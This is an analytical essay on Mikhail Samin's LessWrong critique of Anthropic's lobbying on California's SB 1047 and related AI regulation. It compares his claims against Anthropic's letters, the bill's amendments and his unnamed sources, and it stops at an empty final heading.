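# Mikhail Samin's LessWrong critique of Anthropic's policy lobbying

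## What Samin claimed and the bill at the centre of it

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude AI models. Its founders were researchers who had left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives. They started the company in 2021 and said they would put safety first. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from the most expensive AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill, got many of them, and then sent Newsom a letter that leaned in its favour but did not formally endorse it. The bill's supporters still disagree about whether Anthropic helped or hurt it.

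Mikhail Samin has made the fullest case against Anthropic. He runs two small nonprofits, the AI Governance and Safety Institute and the AI Safety and Governance Fund. He was previously a political activist in Russia, where he also ran a record crowdfunding campaign to print *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He publishes on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009 for essays on reasoning, which has become a main meeting place for people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone.

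Many of those people work at Anthropic or wish it well. According to the forum essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, the safety community broadly supported the founders when they left OpenAI, with its leading voices recommending that engineers apply to Anthropic and allied billionaires investing in it. Many LessWrong authors still support the company's safety work. Anthropic needs the labour and goodwill of Samin's readers, and he wants them to reconsider giving either.

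### How the charge grew

Samin's standalone posts on Anthropic's lobbying all came after the veto. The standalone posts from 2024 cover other topics, including decision theory and Claude 3's remarks about its own consciousness.

Samin made the charge in a 2025 "shortform" post, a note on a running personal thread. It opens "Anthropic employees: stop deferring to Dario on politics," referring to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Samin wrote that Anthropic had lobbied against mandatory RSPs and for the most part had not even supported SB 1047. An RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risk, which calls for stronger safeguards for more capable models. Samin added that Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge of policy, talked about alignment in public but sounded much like OpenAI's lobbyists when he met officials. The post was a few paragraphs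 long and cited no documents.

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, Samin pointed out that the company had dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He put an early draft of a longer critique on a website and asked readers to send him unreported information about the company. He posted the resulting piece, "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", on the evening of 28 November 2025, California time. It drew 68 comments and a score of 291, far above anything else he posted between June 2025 and June 2026.

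Samin made a more serious charge about SB 1047 in the long post. He wrote that Anthropic had worked hard to weaken the bill, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than its competitors only because its own staff objected. He extended his criticism to Anthropic's lobbying in Europe, on New York's RAISE Act (another bill on frontier AI), and on federal preemption, meaning a national law that would override state laws on the same subject. He marked several of these claims as previously unreported and did not name his sources.

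The long post's claim is harder to prove than the shortform note's. The public record is enough to show whether Anthropic endorsed the bill, but a company can decline to endorse a bill because it thinks the bill is flawed. Showing that Anthropic tried to kill the bill requires evidence of intent, either from what its people told legislators in private or from a public act that is hard to explain any other way.

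### What he alleges, and by what standard

Samin argues that Anthropic's conduct does not match its image. He says the other companies in the AI race "performed much worse" on SB 1047 and were more dishonest about it, but he compares Anthropic with an idealised version of itself, one that believed what the real company says about the danger and lobbied accordingly. His argument could therefore be answered with evidence that a company sincerely worried about catastrophe could have had good reasons to object to this particular text, but not by showing that OpenAI or Meta fought the bill harder, even if they did.

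One of the post's main sections is about lobbying. Elsewhere, Samin alleges that Amodei led early investors to believe Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that Anthropic then did so with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. He argues that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, may be too weak to restrain management. He also objects to severance agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed not to, and to Anthropic's unannounced removal of RSP commitments.

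Samin asks people considering a non-safety job at Anthropic to judge from the evidence whether its leaders deserve their trust. He asks current staff to think seriously about giving up work on general AI capabilities, or to press for stronger governance. He also lists questions for employees to ask themselves and management. One is why Anthropic is "consistently against the kinds of regulation that would slow everyone down". Another is what evidence would make them leave, which he asks them to write down in advance.

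### The image he measures against

Samin cites Amodei's July 2023 testimony before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee for the company's public position on regulation. In Samin's paraphrase, Amodei advocated legislation that would mandate testing and auditing at regular checkpoints during training, including tests of whether an autonomous system could escape control, and require all models to meet certain standards before deployment.

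The paraphrase is fair on the main point. Amodei told the senators that the law should require new and more powerful models to pass safety tests before the public could use them, and that outside parties and government national security experts should carry out some of the tests.

But Samin leaves out a qualification from the same testimony. Amodei warned that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, and he asked Congress to fund research on measurement so that a testing regime would work. A reader of the whole statement would have expected Anthropic to favour compulsory testing but worry about rules introduced before the tests were ready. The company gave that worry a great deal of weight a year later. Amodei was also addressing Congress about federal law, not discussing a particular bill, so his testimony committed Anthropic to a principle but left open what it should do about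 a flawed state bill.

Samin also judges Anthropic against "Core Views on AI Safety", which the company published in March 2023. Anthropic wrote there that controlling advanced AI might prove extremely hard or impossible, and that it should act as if this could be so until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. If the evidence turned out bad, its role would be to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. Samin reasons that a company with this view ought to want governments to be able to step in before a catastrophe, since in the bad case there may be no second chance. This argument is stronger than the one from the testimony because it depends only on Anthropic having meant what it wrote about the risk, not on Amodei having promised anything about state law. It leaves open whether the powers in SB 1047 would have reduced that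 risk.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 and amended it several times on its way through the legislature. The July 2024 version matters most here because Anthropic wrote its first letter about that text.

The bill applied at the outset to "covered models", those whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. A model had to cross both lines. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of the time, performed something like 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations would have taken about 70 million chip-hours. At two dollars an hour that comes to roughly $140 million. The two lines thus lay close together in 2024, and the cost condition was there mostly for later years, when cheaper chips would have brought 10^26 operations within reach of much smaller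 firms. (The bill also reached some heavily modified versions of covered models.)

*Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that an earlier draft also covered models trained with less computing power if they were likely to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. This clause accounted for improvements in algorithms. The draft also included a "limited duty exemption" to ease the burden on less dangerous models. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argues that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety.

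Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to adopt a **safety and security protocol (SSP)**, a written plan for managing catastrophic risk, and then follow it and review it every year. The plan had to include testing good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. "Reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty, but a court could still have applied the standard to a developer's judgement. An SSP is essentially an RSP required by law, which is why Samin's complaints about mandatory RSPs and SB 1047 overlap so much.

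The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a covered model. This alarmed people who release models openly for others to download and run. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, argued in an open letter that the bill did not address how a shutdown would work for such models and could freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). But by that summer, Wiener had limited the requirement to copies the developer still controlled, which answered much of the objection.

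The bill would have created a new state agency, the **Frontier Model Division**, to issue guidance, receive developers' yearly certificates of compliance and, from 2027, adjust the computing threshold. Developers would have had to consider this guidance, which did not yet exist, when writing their SSPs.

California's Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the bill's rules, ask a court to order it to stop, and seek penalties of up to a tenth of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and more for later ones. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, a first penalty could reach about $10 million. The Attorney General could act before any disaster occurred. Anthropic called this power **pre-harm enforcement** in its July letter, in a passage that a commenter quotes under the forum post *Re Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. It proposed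 replacing the power with deterrence, so that companies would be held responsible for the catastrophes they caused. The later argument concerns this provision more than any other.

Samin also discusses the bill's know-your-customer rule and whistleblower provisions. The know-your-customer rule required cloud providers to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. It applied to companies such as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and hardly affected Anthropic itself. The whistleblower provisions prohibited developers from stopping employees who wanted to report violations to the authorities, or punishing those who did.

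### From introduction to veto

The bill spent a little under eight months between introduction and veto.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May | The state Senate passes it and sends it to the Assembly |
| June | Wiener adds the $100 million condition |
| 23 July | Anthropic sends its "Support If Amended" letter, a formal offer to back the bill if named changes are made |
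| 15 August | The Assembly's Appropriations Committee approves the bill with amendments that drop the Frontier Model Division and narrow pre-harm enforcement |
| 21 August | Anthropic writes to Newsom about the amended bill |
| 28–29 August | The Assembly passes the bill and the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

The July letter became public within two days, when Axios quoted from it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill targeted models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic had not pressed Newsom's objection, as its requests left the size and cost thresholds in place.

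Among the other large developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Its author, who favoured the bill, writes that Anthropic "dithered" over an earlier version but eventually came out in support. Samin denies that Anthropic came out in support. He believes that no letter of support ever existed and that the company let its employees think one did.

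## Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 compared with Samin's account

Anthropic stated its position on SB 1047 in two letters, one to a committee chair in July 2024 and one to Newsom in August. Samin relies on both. He misreports several of the July requests, but his claims about what Amodei left out of the August letter are better supported.

### The July letter

Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the company's letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood but did support its "safety core", meaning that frontier developers should have something like an SSP, that the public deserved honesty about how these plans worked, and that companies should have an incentive to make them effective. He added that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to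 manage catastrophic risks on its own.

Anthropic proposed to provide the incentive through what it called deterrence. A company would write and publish its own SSP, and the state would not prescribe its contents. If a defect in the plan then contributed to a catastrophe, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. The company could share liability even if somebody else had used its model to do the damage. Dempsey contrasted this with the case of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. The laptop's maker cannot prevent that and is not liable, but a developer can train an AI system to refuse, so it has a duty to take reasonable measures.

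Anthropic argued against stricter rules on the grounds that nobody yet knew what good rules were. Its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and found many ambiguities in it when they first applied it to a product launch. Dempsey thought there was a substantial risk that the bill and the state agencies would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes.

In the letter, Anthropic made six main requests and nine it called minor. The main ones were to narrow pre-harm enforcement, make the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol a factor in liability, abolish the Frontier Model Division, delete a rule on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, delete the know-your-customer rule, and narrow the whistleblower provisions. Anthropic committed to supporting the bill if legislators made all the changes, but said it "may or may not" do so if they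 made only some.

### What Samin gets right and wrong about it

Anthropic wanted to keep three grounds for enforcement before harm: a company's failure to develop, publish or implement an SSP, materially false statements about one, and an imminent catastrophic risk to public safety. Samin writes instead that it opposed "any form of pre-harm enforcement whatsoever". Anthropic did write the sentence he quotes, which asks legislators to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes", but the detailed list of changes a page later is less sweeping.

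Even so, Anthropic wanted to remove an important power. Under the July bill, the Attorney General could sue a developer that published a weak plan and followed it faithfully, because its testing did not give reasonable assurance against catastrophe. Under Anthropic's version, the state would have had to wait until harm had happened or was imminent. Samin also makes this narrower complaint, and it is accurate.

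Samin also says that Anthropic opposed audits of companies' compliance with their own SSPs. The July letter contains no such request. But Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who analysed the August amendments, listed optional audits among the things Anthropic had sought and failed to get, so the company may have raised the point elsewhere.

Samin is wrong that Anthropic opposed a requirement to develop SSPs. In the passage he cites, the company objects to the state setting standards for SSPs and enforcing them with large penalties. But the first item in Anthropic's proposed framework is that companies training models for more than $100 million "should be required to establish and publish an SSP". Samin presents the August letter as an admission that mandatory SSPs were a benefit, although Anthropic had already asked for them in July.

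Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee who had publicly supported SB 1047, replied to Samin's shortform note that a law should require developers to have something like an RSP. He opposed laws that spelled out specific RSP-like requirements, because locking in the thinking of about 2023 would have been a serious mistake. Samin answered that, as far as he knew, Anthropic had not unequivocally supported even the general requirement. Anthropic's July letter is good evidence that it had unequivocally supported that requirement.

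Samin again overstates a real request when he says Anthropic wanted the whistleblower protections removed. Anthropic asked to limit them to reports about false statements or noncompliance with the SSP, and to drop the requirements that covered contractors and subcontractors. Even so, if a company was following its own inadequate plan, an employee who thought a model was dangerous would have had to rely on California's existing Labor Code for protection.

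Samin is right that Anthropic wanted no new agency and asked to delete the know-your-customer rule. Anthropic said the rule duplicated federal requirements, but Samin suspects that Amazon's interests were the real reason. Dempsey argued that the Frontier Model Division would have a vague mandate and no firsthand experience of building frontier models, and that many people reasonably feared it would harm startups. Samin calls this fear ridiculous because the bill covered only frontier companies, and he cites the UK's AI Security Institute as proof that a government can hire the necessary experts. The British example answers the objection about expertise well, but the fear for startups was somewhat more justified than he allows. Smaller firms often modify other companies' models, and until August the bill had no spending floor for such work that was protected from agency changes.

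### Tegmark's charge

Samin's public example of an attempt to kill the bill comes from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Tegmark told Vox in August 2024 that Anthropic had introduced amendments that touched on the remit of every committee in the legislature, giving each one another opportunity to kill the bill. He called this "a cynical procedural move" and said separately that it was "straight out of Big Tech's playbook". Samin combines the two remarks into a single quotation without changing their meaning.

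An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the current version of the bill could blunt America's competitive edge, and that the company wanted to refocus it on frontier safety and away from approaches that could not adapt quickly enough. The reply defends the content of the amendments but does not address the procedural accusation.

Tegmark's accusation is hard to establish from the letter. Anthropic's requests cover labour law, cloud computing, pricing, liability and the structure of state government, but the bill already covered those subjects, and most of the requests would have deleted or narrowed its provisions. A company that sincerely wanted a shorter bill would have touched the same subjects. The Appropriations Committee adopted many of the changes on 15 August, and the Assembly still passed the bill two weeks later. Tegmark may have known more about how Anthropic presented its amendments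 in Sacramento, but without that knowledge his accusation is an inference about motive.

### The August amendments

*California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Wiener appreciated the July letter's detailed feedback and that his team was positive about the "bulk" of its proposals, but that he was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement. A researcher at a top AI company also told Lovely that their safety colleagues seemed broadly supportive of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter".

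On 15 August Wiener conceded much of it. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which helped write the bill. Developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The state's existing Government Operations Agency would take over the main duties of the Frontier Model Division.

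TechCrunch reported that day that the changes came from "AI firm Anthropic and other opponents", according to an extract in Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* attributes to Anthropic the removal of the power to sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe, and quotes Wiener as believing that he had addressed the company's "core concerns". TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes him as saying that the amendments did not reflect all of the company's requests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the bill closely, welcomed many of the changes in his *Guide to SB 1047* but thought that a few big compromises in line with Anthropic's letter had weakened the bill's protections.

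### Amodei's letter and the word "halfway"

Amodei signed the second letter, which Anthropic (2024) sent to Newsom on 21 August. He wrote that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this. He thought companies like Anthropic could probably manage compliance. The benefits he listed included requiring companies to adopt safety and security protocols (SSPs) and be honest about them, and clarifying liability when a company's model contributed to a disaster. He also thought the bill would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk.

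Amodei's remaining worries were mostly about enforcement. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its language about reasonable care. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred. He called this "a vector for overreach". He added that legislators had not addressed the know-your-customer rule, the short deadline for reporting incidents or the breadth of the whistleblower protections.

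Samin disputes the word "halfway", counting five of Anthropic's requests as fully met, three as partly met and only one, on the reporting deadline, as refused. The letter has fifteen bulleted requests, so he must have grouped some or left some out. The table compares all fifteen with the changes Calvin lists and the complaints Amodei still had.

| Request in July | Bill after the August amendments | Result |
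|---|---|---|
| Narrow pre-harm enforcement | Penalties need harm or imminent risk; injunctions remain available earlier | Partly met |
| Make SSP quality a factor in liability | Added | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished; another agency takes its main duties | Partly met |
| Delete the uniform pricing rule | Deleted | Met |
| Delete the know-your-customer rule | Kept | Not met |
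| Limit whistleblower protection to SSP matters | No such limit | Not met |
| Relax demands for precise, reproducible tests | Developers specify tests before deployment, no longer before training | Partly met |
| Remove a possible bar on outside testing | No change listed | Unclear |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Perjury removed | Met |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations; drop the catch-all harm | No change listed | Unclear |
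| Publish a redacted SSP in place of filing it with the Division | Published, with a copy to the Attorney General | Met |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors may use the developer's own process | Partly met |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | Partly met |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Bill no longer names deletion as a remedy | Met |
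| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Still 72 hours | Not met |

In total, five of Anthropic's requests were met, five were partly met, three were not met and two are unclear, so Samin's figure of one refusal is too low. One of Anthropic's six main requests concerned the know-your-customer rule, which stayed in the bill, as did the 72-hour deadline. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also includes the deadline in its summary of the bill. Amodei, in contrast, was slightly unfair to legislators, since he gave them no credit for easing the whistleblower duties on contractors.

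"Halfway" is reasonable by simple count, but Anthropic did better on the objections it had put first. It won most of what it wanted on both pre-harm enforcement and the new agency. On penalties, the amended bill went further than the company had asked. Anthropic had been willing to let the state enforce the duty to publish an SSP before any harm occurred, but under the amended bill the state could seek a penalty for failing to publish one only if the failure caused harm or imminent danger. Otherwise, the state would have to seek an injunction.

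Two of Samin's smaller complaints about the August letter are not well supported. He says Anthropic called for "very adaptable regulation" instead of SB 1047, but Amodei offered this as general advice that would apply whether or not the bill became law. Samin also says Anthropic blamed the opposition on the bill being "insufficiently clean". Amodei wrote that the bill had attracted so much opposition "in part" because its proponents had been slow to minimise unnecessary burdens, and he did not use Samin's phrase. Samin is right that this explanation omits the campaign by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which made false statements about what the bill required and which Lovely describes as the most coordinated and intense opposition.

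### Liability after harm or enforcement before it

Samin's main objection to deterrence is that ordinary law lets the authorities act before an accident, as when the police stop a reckless driver who has not hit anyone. Tegmark told Vox that Anthropic's proposal was like banning the US Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials. Both comparisons assume that the authorities know what conduct is safe, as they do with driving and, after long experience, with drugs. Anthropic argued that no comparable knowledge existed for AI. A rule requiring the wrong tests could take up the time of the few people able to devise better ones.

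One LessWrong commenter thought this drawback was small because companies could still do more than the guidance suggested. In the commenter's view, even a 20 to 40 per cent chance of useful guidance would make the agency worth having. Those percentages were guesses, but Anthropic never showed that bad guidance would do enough damage to outweigh the chance of good guidance.

The timeline in Amodei's letter also weakens his position. Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse could come in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. On those figures, the danger could arrive before the rules. Anthropic relied on liability to cover the gap, but liability works best for harms that a company can pay for. A firm might survive a judgment for $500 million, the bill's threshold for damage. It could not compensate the victims of an engineered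 pandemic, and if an AI system escaped human control, there might be no court left to hear the case. Dempsey had written that sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in "at their own peril", but their decision would also put everyone else at risk.

Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophic risk answers part of this objection, because the state could act once it saw the danger coming. But someone in government would have to recognise the danger, and Anthropic wanted to abolish the body most likely to acquire the expertise to do so. This was a weak arrangement for a company that had promised to act as if alignment might prove impossible. The case for deterrence is much stronger if the main threat is misuse that courts and companies would survive. Misuse is the only threat Amodei describes in any detail in the August letter, whereas in July Dempsey had also mentioned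 AI systems acting autonomously in destructive ways.

### Whether the August letter was support

Samin says that letters of support in Sacramento state their position in the subject line, and that the governor's staff will not file a letter as support if the subject line does not. Amodei's subject line was only "SB 1047 (Wiener)". Dempsey's had added "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", so the company knew the convention.

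The observation is correct, but Samin infers a lot from it. He cites guides to legislative advocacy, which explain how to write such letters but cannot establish how Newsom's office handled this one. It seems unlikely that the governor's advisers on a famous bill overlooked a leading AI company's opinion because of the letter's heading. Reporters noticed that opinion. Fortune (2024) wrote that Anthropic had "cautiously supported the bill", and THE Journal reported that the company had announced its support. Samin grants that the letter did more good than silence would have, since it helped undercut claims that the bill would ruin the industry.

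The body of the letter is better evidence for Samin's view. Amodei told Newsom that he hoped to inform the governor's decision, but did not ask him to sign the bill. Such a request would have been early on 21 August, before the Assembly had voted, but Anthropic had a month between the bill's final passage and the veto to send one. When the company backed a different California bill the next year, it put the word "endorsing" in the headline of its announcement (Anthropic, 2025).

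In its August letter, Anthropic therefore gave a favourable opinion of the bill but did not endorse it. This broke no promise, because its July commitment was conditional on getting every change. It is still fair to criticise the company for winning its central demands and then leaving the governor to work out whether it wanted the bill.

### The defence that the stronger bill was not viable

Samin charged that Anthropic watered down SB 1047, tried to kill it, and did better than its rivals only under internal pressure. An Anthropic employee, commenting on his post, called these charges "complicated, false, and false". The employee said the first was complicated because Anthropic had proposed moving from a strong bill that was not viable to a weaker one that was, and Newsom had vetoed the result anyway.

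A sceptical commenter asked how Anthropic's leaders could have been so confident that the original bill was not viable. The commenter argued that strong support from one of the three or so major companies would surely have improved its chances, and that Anthropic could have said the bill was best as it stood even while expecting a compromise. The commenter was not surprised that a company had found a reason not to support its own regulation. One reply was that politics at this level requires expertise and a lot of specific context. That may be true, but the reply contained nothing an outsider could check.

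The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 before Anthropic wrote its letter, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) recorded in June, so the legislature was not the obstacle. If the stronger bill was not viable, the reason must have been Newsom, who was under pressure from prominent members of his own party. Fortune names Nancy Pelosi, the congressman Ro Khanna and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, among the bill's opponents. Anthropic's argument in July that a simpler bill could attract broader support is some evidence that it had viability in mind. But the company argued at greater length that the original enforcement powers were a mistake in themselves, so the employee's explanation covers only part of its reasoning.

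Newsom's veto can support either side. If he would not sign the weaker bill, he would probably have refused the stronger one too, in which case the public lost nothing from Anthropic's amendments. But the justification for the amendments was that they would get the bill signed, and he vetoed it anyway.

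## Private lobbying, unnamed sources and the dispute over trust

Samin alleges that Anthropic tried to kill SB 1047, which goes beyond anything in the company's letters. He relies on unnamed sources for this claim and for most of his allegations about lobbying in Europe and Washington.

| Claim | Basis Samin gives |
|---|---|
| In private European meetings, Anthropic representatives opposed government-required RSPs, with the same talking points as OpenAI's | Reports from European policymakers and nonprofit staff |
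| In May 2025 somebody warned members of Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust that it planned to join other companies in weakening or killing the EU's code of practice for advanced AI | A phrase from the warning, with no author given |
| Anthropic's leaders softened on SB 1047 only after staff objected | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic fought the know-your-customer rule for Amazon's benefit | None stated |
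| In December 2024 Jack Clark pressed Congressman Jay Obernolte for federal preemption of state AI laws | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic backed a US limit on AI chip exports to keep Saudi investment from OpenAI | Unnamed; he calls it "somewhat speculative" and could not confirm it with several independent sources |

In a note to the post, Samin says that he withholds most of his sources' identities to protect them, is confident that they know the matters they describe, and has reviewed supporting documents "in some cases", though he does not say which. He left out other information because it could have identified a source or because he could not verify it with multiple independent sources. This suggests that he usually wanted more than one source before publishing, but he never states that as a rule. A newspaper editor would normally have asked whether the Obernolte claim came from a document,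 from two people in the room, or from two people who heard the story from a third, but a reader of the post cannot tell.

A reader caught one misattributed quotation near the start of the post. Samin had quoted an Anthropic employee as saying in early 2023 that the company wanted to be near the front on AI capabilities but not in the lead, but the words were another LessWrong user's recollection of what an employee had told him. Samin labelled the quotation an approximate recollection, checked with that user, then deleted it and apologised. He handled the mistake well, but he could correct it only because somebody recognised the words. Outsiders cannot catch a mistake in the claims above this way.

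Official records help only a little. Companies disclose their federal lobbying every quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy among its subjects. Details like these could show that Anthropic lobbied Congress on AI in late 2024, but not what Clark asked Obernolte for. Federal disclosures also do not cover meetings in Brussels or Sacramento.

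### How plausible the separate claims are

Samin had made a version of the European claim months before the long post. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he wrote that people representing Anthropic had argued against government-required RSPs, but that he could not describe where they had done so without revealing who had told him. He suggested asking Clark whether it had happened. One commenter replied that Anthropic's people had said roughly the same in public, arguing that rules written too early would suit future models poorly.

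Samin's claim that Anthropic opposed required RSPs in talks with Europeans is easier to believe, but less damaging, in light of the company's July letter on SB 1047. In the letter, Anthropic wanted the state to require a safety plan but not to dictate its contents. A listener could easily have summarised this position as opposition to required RSPs, and Samin made that mistake when he described the letter. Anthropic contradicted its public position if it told Europeans that governments should not require any plan, but not if it only opposed fixed contents. Samin's one-sentence account does not settle which it was.

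Even if Samin reports the claim about the EU code accurately, it shows only that somebody feared Anthropic planned to lobby against the code and told people who could look into it. Yet his conclusion lists this lobbying among Anthropic's "unambiguously bad actions", and nothing earlier in the post supports treating the feared plan as something Anthropic did. Anthropic later signed the code, although a company can try to weaken a text before signing it.

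On SB 1047, Samin says Anthropic's leaders first told employees that a "patchwork" of state rules would be terrible and that the company should push only for federal legislation. He says that after staff objected, Anthropic reduced its opposition and sent the July letter. Some of this fits what is public. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, in September 2025, it wrote that it still preferred federal action to "a patchwork of state regulations". Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who had backed SB 1047, wrote in the shortform thread that many other lab employees had supported it too.

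It is therefore easy to believe that people inside Anthropic argued. But Samin says that internal pressure was the only reason Anthropic behaved better than its rivals, and his sources could hardly have known that. They may have seen staff object and the company then change its position, but they could not have seen what its leaders would have done without the objections. The Anthropic employee who answered the long post called Samin's claim about internal pressure false.

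### Amazon and the know-your-customer rule

Samin seems to have inferred the Amazon claim. He reasons that because the know-your-customer rule burdened Amazon and hardly affected Anthropic, Amazon's interests must explain why Anthropic lobbied "very hard" against it. He then uses this inference to cast doubt on a memo in which Amodei wrote that the company should "hold firm" if investors asked for concessions. A commenter noted that Amodei was discussing money from Gulf states, and Samin reworded the passage but kept the argument.

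Anthropic's July letter partly supports him, since deleting the rule was one of the company's main requests. Another was to delete the rule on uniform pricing. That would also have helped a seller of computing power, but the rule covered AI models too, so it affected Anthropic directly.

Anthropic's conduct in August counts against Samin's theory. Amodei wrote favourably to Newsom while the rule was still in the bill, when a company lobbying mainly for Amazon would have had good reason to oppose the bill. Samin answers that by withholding formal support, Anthropic could tell Amazon it had not backed the bill and tell its own staff that it had. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a hostile letter would also have served Amazon. He cites no message from Amazon and nobody who saw one. Anthropic's stated reason for objecting to the rule, that it duplicated federal requirements,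 may have been the real one.

### Clark and Obernolte

A commenter called the Obernolte claim very strong and impossible to evaluate without more context. The commenter wanted to know what Obernolte already thought about preemption when Clark spoke to him. If Obernolte was planning a bill and had told Clark about it, Clark may have been responding to that. The commenter would be "very dubious" of any suggestion that Clark came up with the idea and pitched it to Congress.

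Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes Obernolte in an April 2024 interview calling it "the wrong path" for Washington to require licences for frontier models. He chaired the House AI Task Force and had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, so he did not need Clark to make him sceptical of strict regulation. But opposing federal licences is different from wanting to override state laws, and Clark could still have encouraged him to take that further step.

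The terms of federal preemption matter as much as who raised the subject. A federal law that replaced state rules with compulsory testing might have made the public safer, but replacing them with nothing would have removed the only rules in place. Samin does not report which kind of law Clark wanted. Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. If Clark privately asked for something similar in December 2024, Samin has a serious case that the company took different positions in private and in public, but the positions may be consistent if Clark asked for preemption as part of a strong federal law.

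### Similar reports from other people

Like Samin, Henshall (2024) reported a gap between what AI companies advocate in public and in private. Henshall wrote in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, a Time magazine article, that many companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but took a different line in closed-door meetings. An extract posted by the forum user Espiritdescali attributes the claim to congressional staffers and advocates, who said the companies tended to push for light-touch and voluntary rules. Henshall's interviewees included two staffers, two nonprofit advocates and two named experts.

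Henshall names Amodei among the executives who had called for regulation. But Samin's quotation omits some text before the part about private meetings, which refers only to "the same companies". Henshall was describing a large field, in which 451 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023 and four technology giants each spent more than $10 million on lobbying of all kinds. The article makes it more likely that any given AI company was softer on regulation in private, but it does not report what Anthropic's lobbyists said.

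In a 2024 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user wrote that "a few DC and EU people" had described Anthropic and others as more clearly against regulation in private than in public. The user had tried to get a source to go on the record, even just to confirm what Anthropic had said at which meeting, but all of them had declined. A second commenter had heard similar things. The first also thought people should not be shocked by Anthropic's July letter, because Amodei and Clark openly opposed strong regulation.

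This comment came before Samin's posts on the subject, so he did not start the story, but both accounts may come from the same people. Few outsiders attend such meetings in Europe, and both writers know people who worry about AI risk, so it would be unwise to treat their accounts as independent. Henshall's interviewees are less likely to overlap with Samin's European sources, since they were talking about Congress.

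An Anthropic employee replied to Samin that they too had a lot of non-public information, and that it pointed "in very different directions". The employee said that several of his citations came from people who had lied about the company before, and that he had interpreted many others in a hostile way. In some cases, the employee accepted the facts but disagreed with Samin's interpretation. The employee did not name the people they accused of lying, and may have meant people Samin quotes by name. Samin offered to hear corrections in confidence, and added that several people had shown him misleading personal messages from Clark.

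Neither side's private evidence should change an outsider's view much. One commenter objected that the employee was in effect asking readers to defer to the employee's judgement, and Samin asks for much the same deference whenever he cites a source he cannot name. But Samin cannot prove his claims without exposing people who trusted him, while Clark could easily confirm or deny the conversation with Obernolte.

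### Whether "untrustworthy" follows

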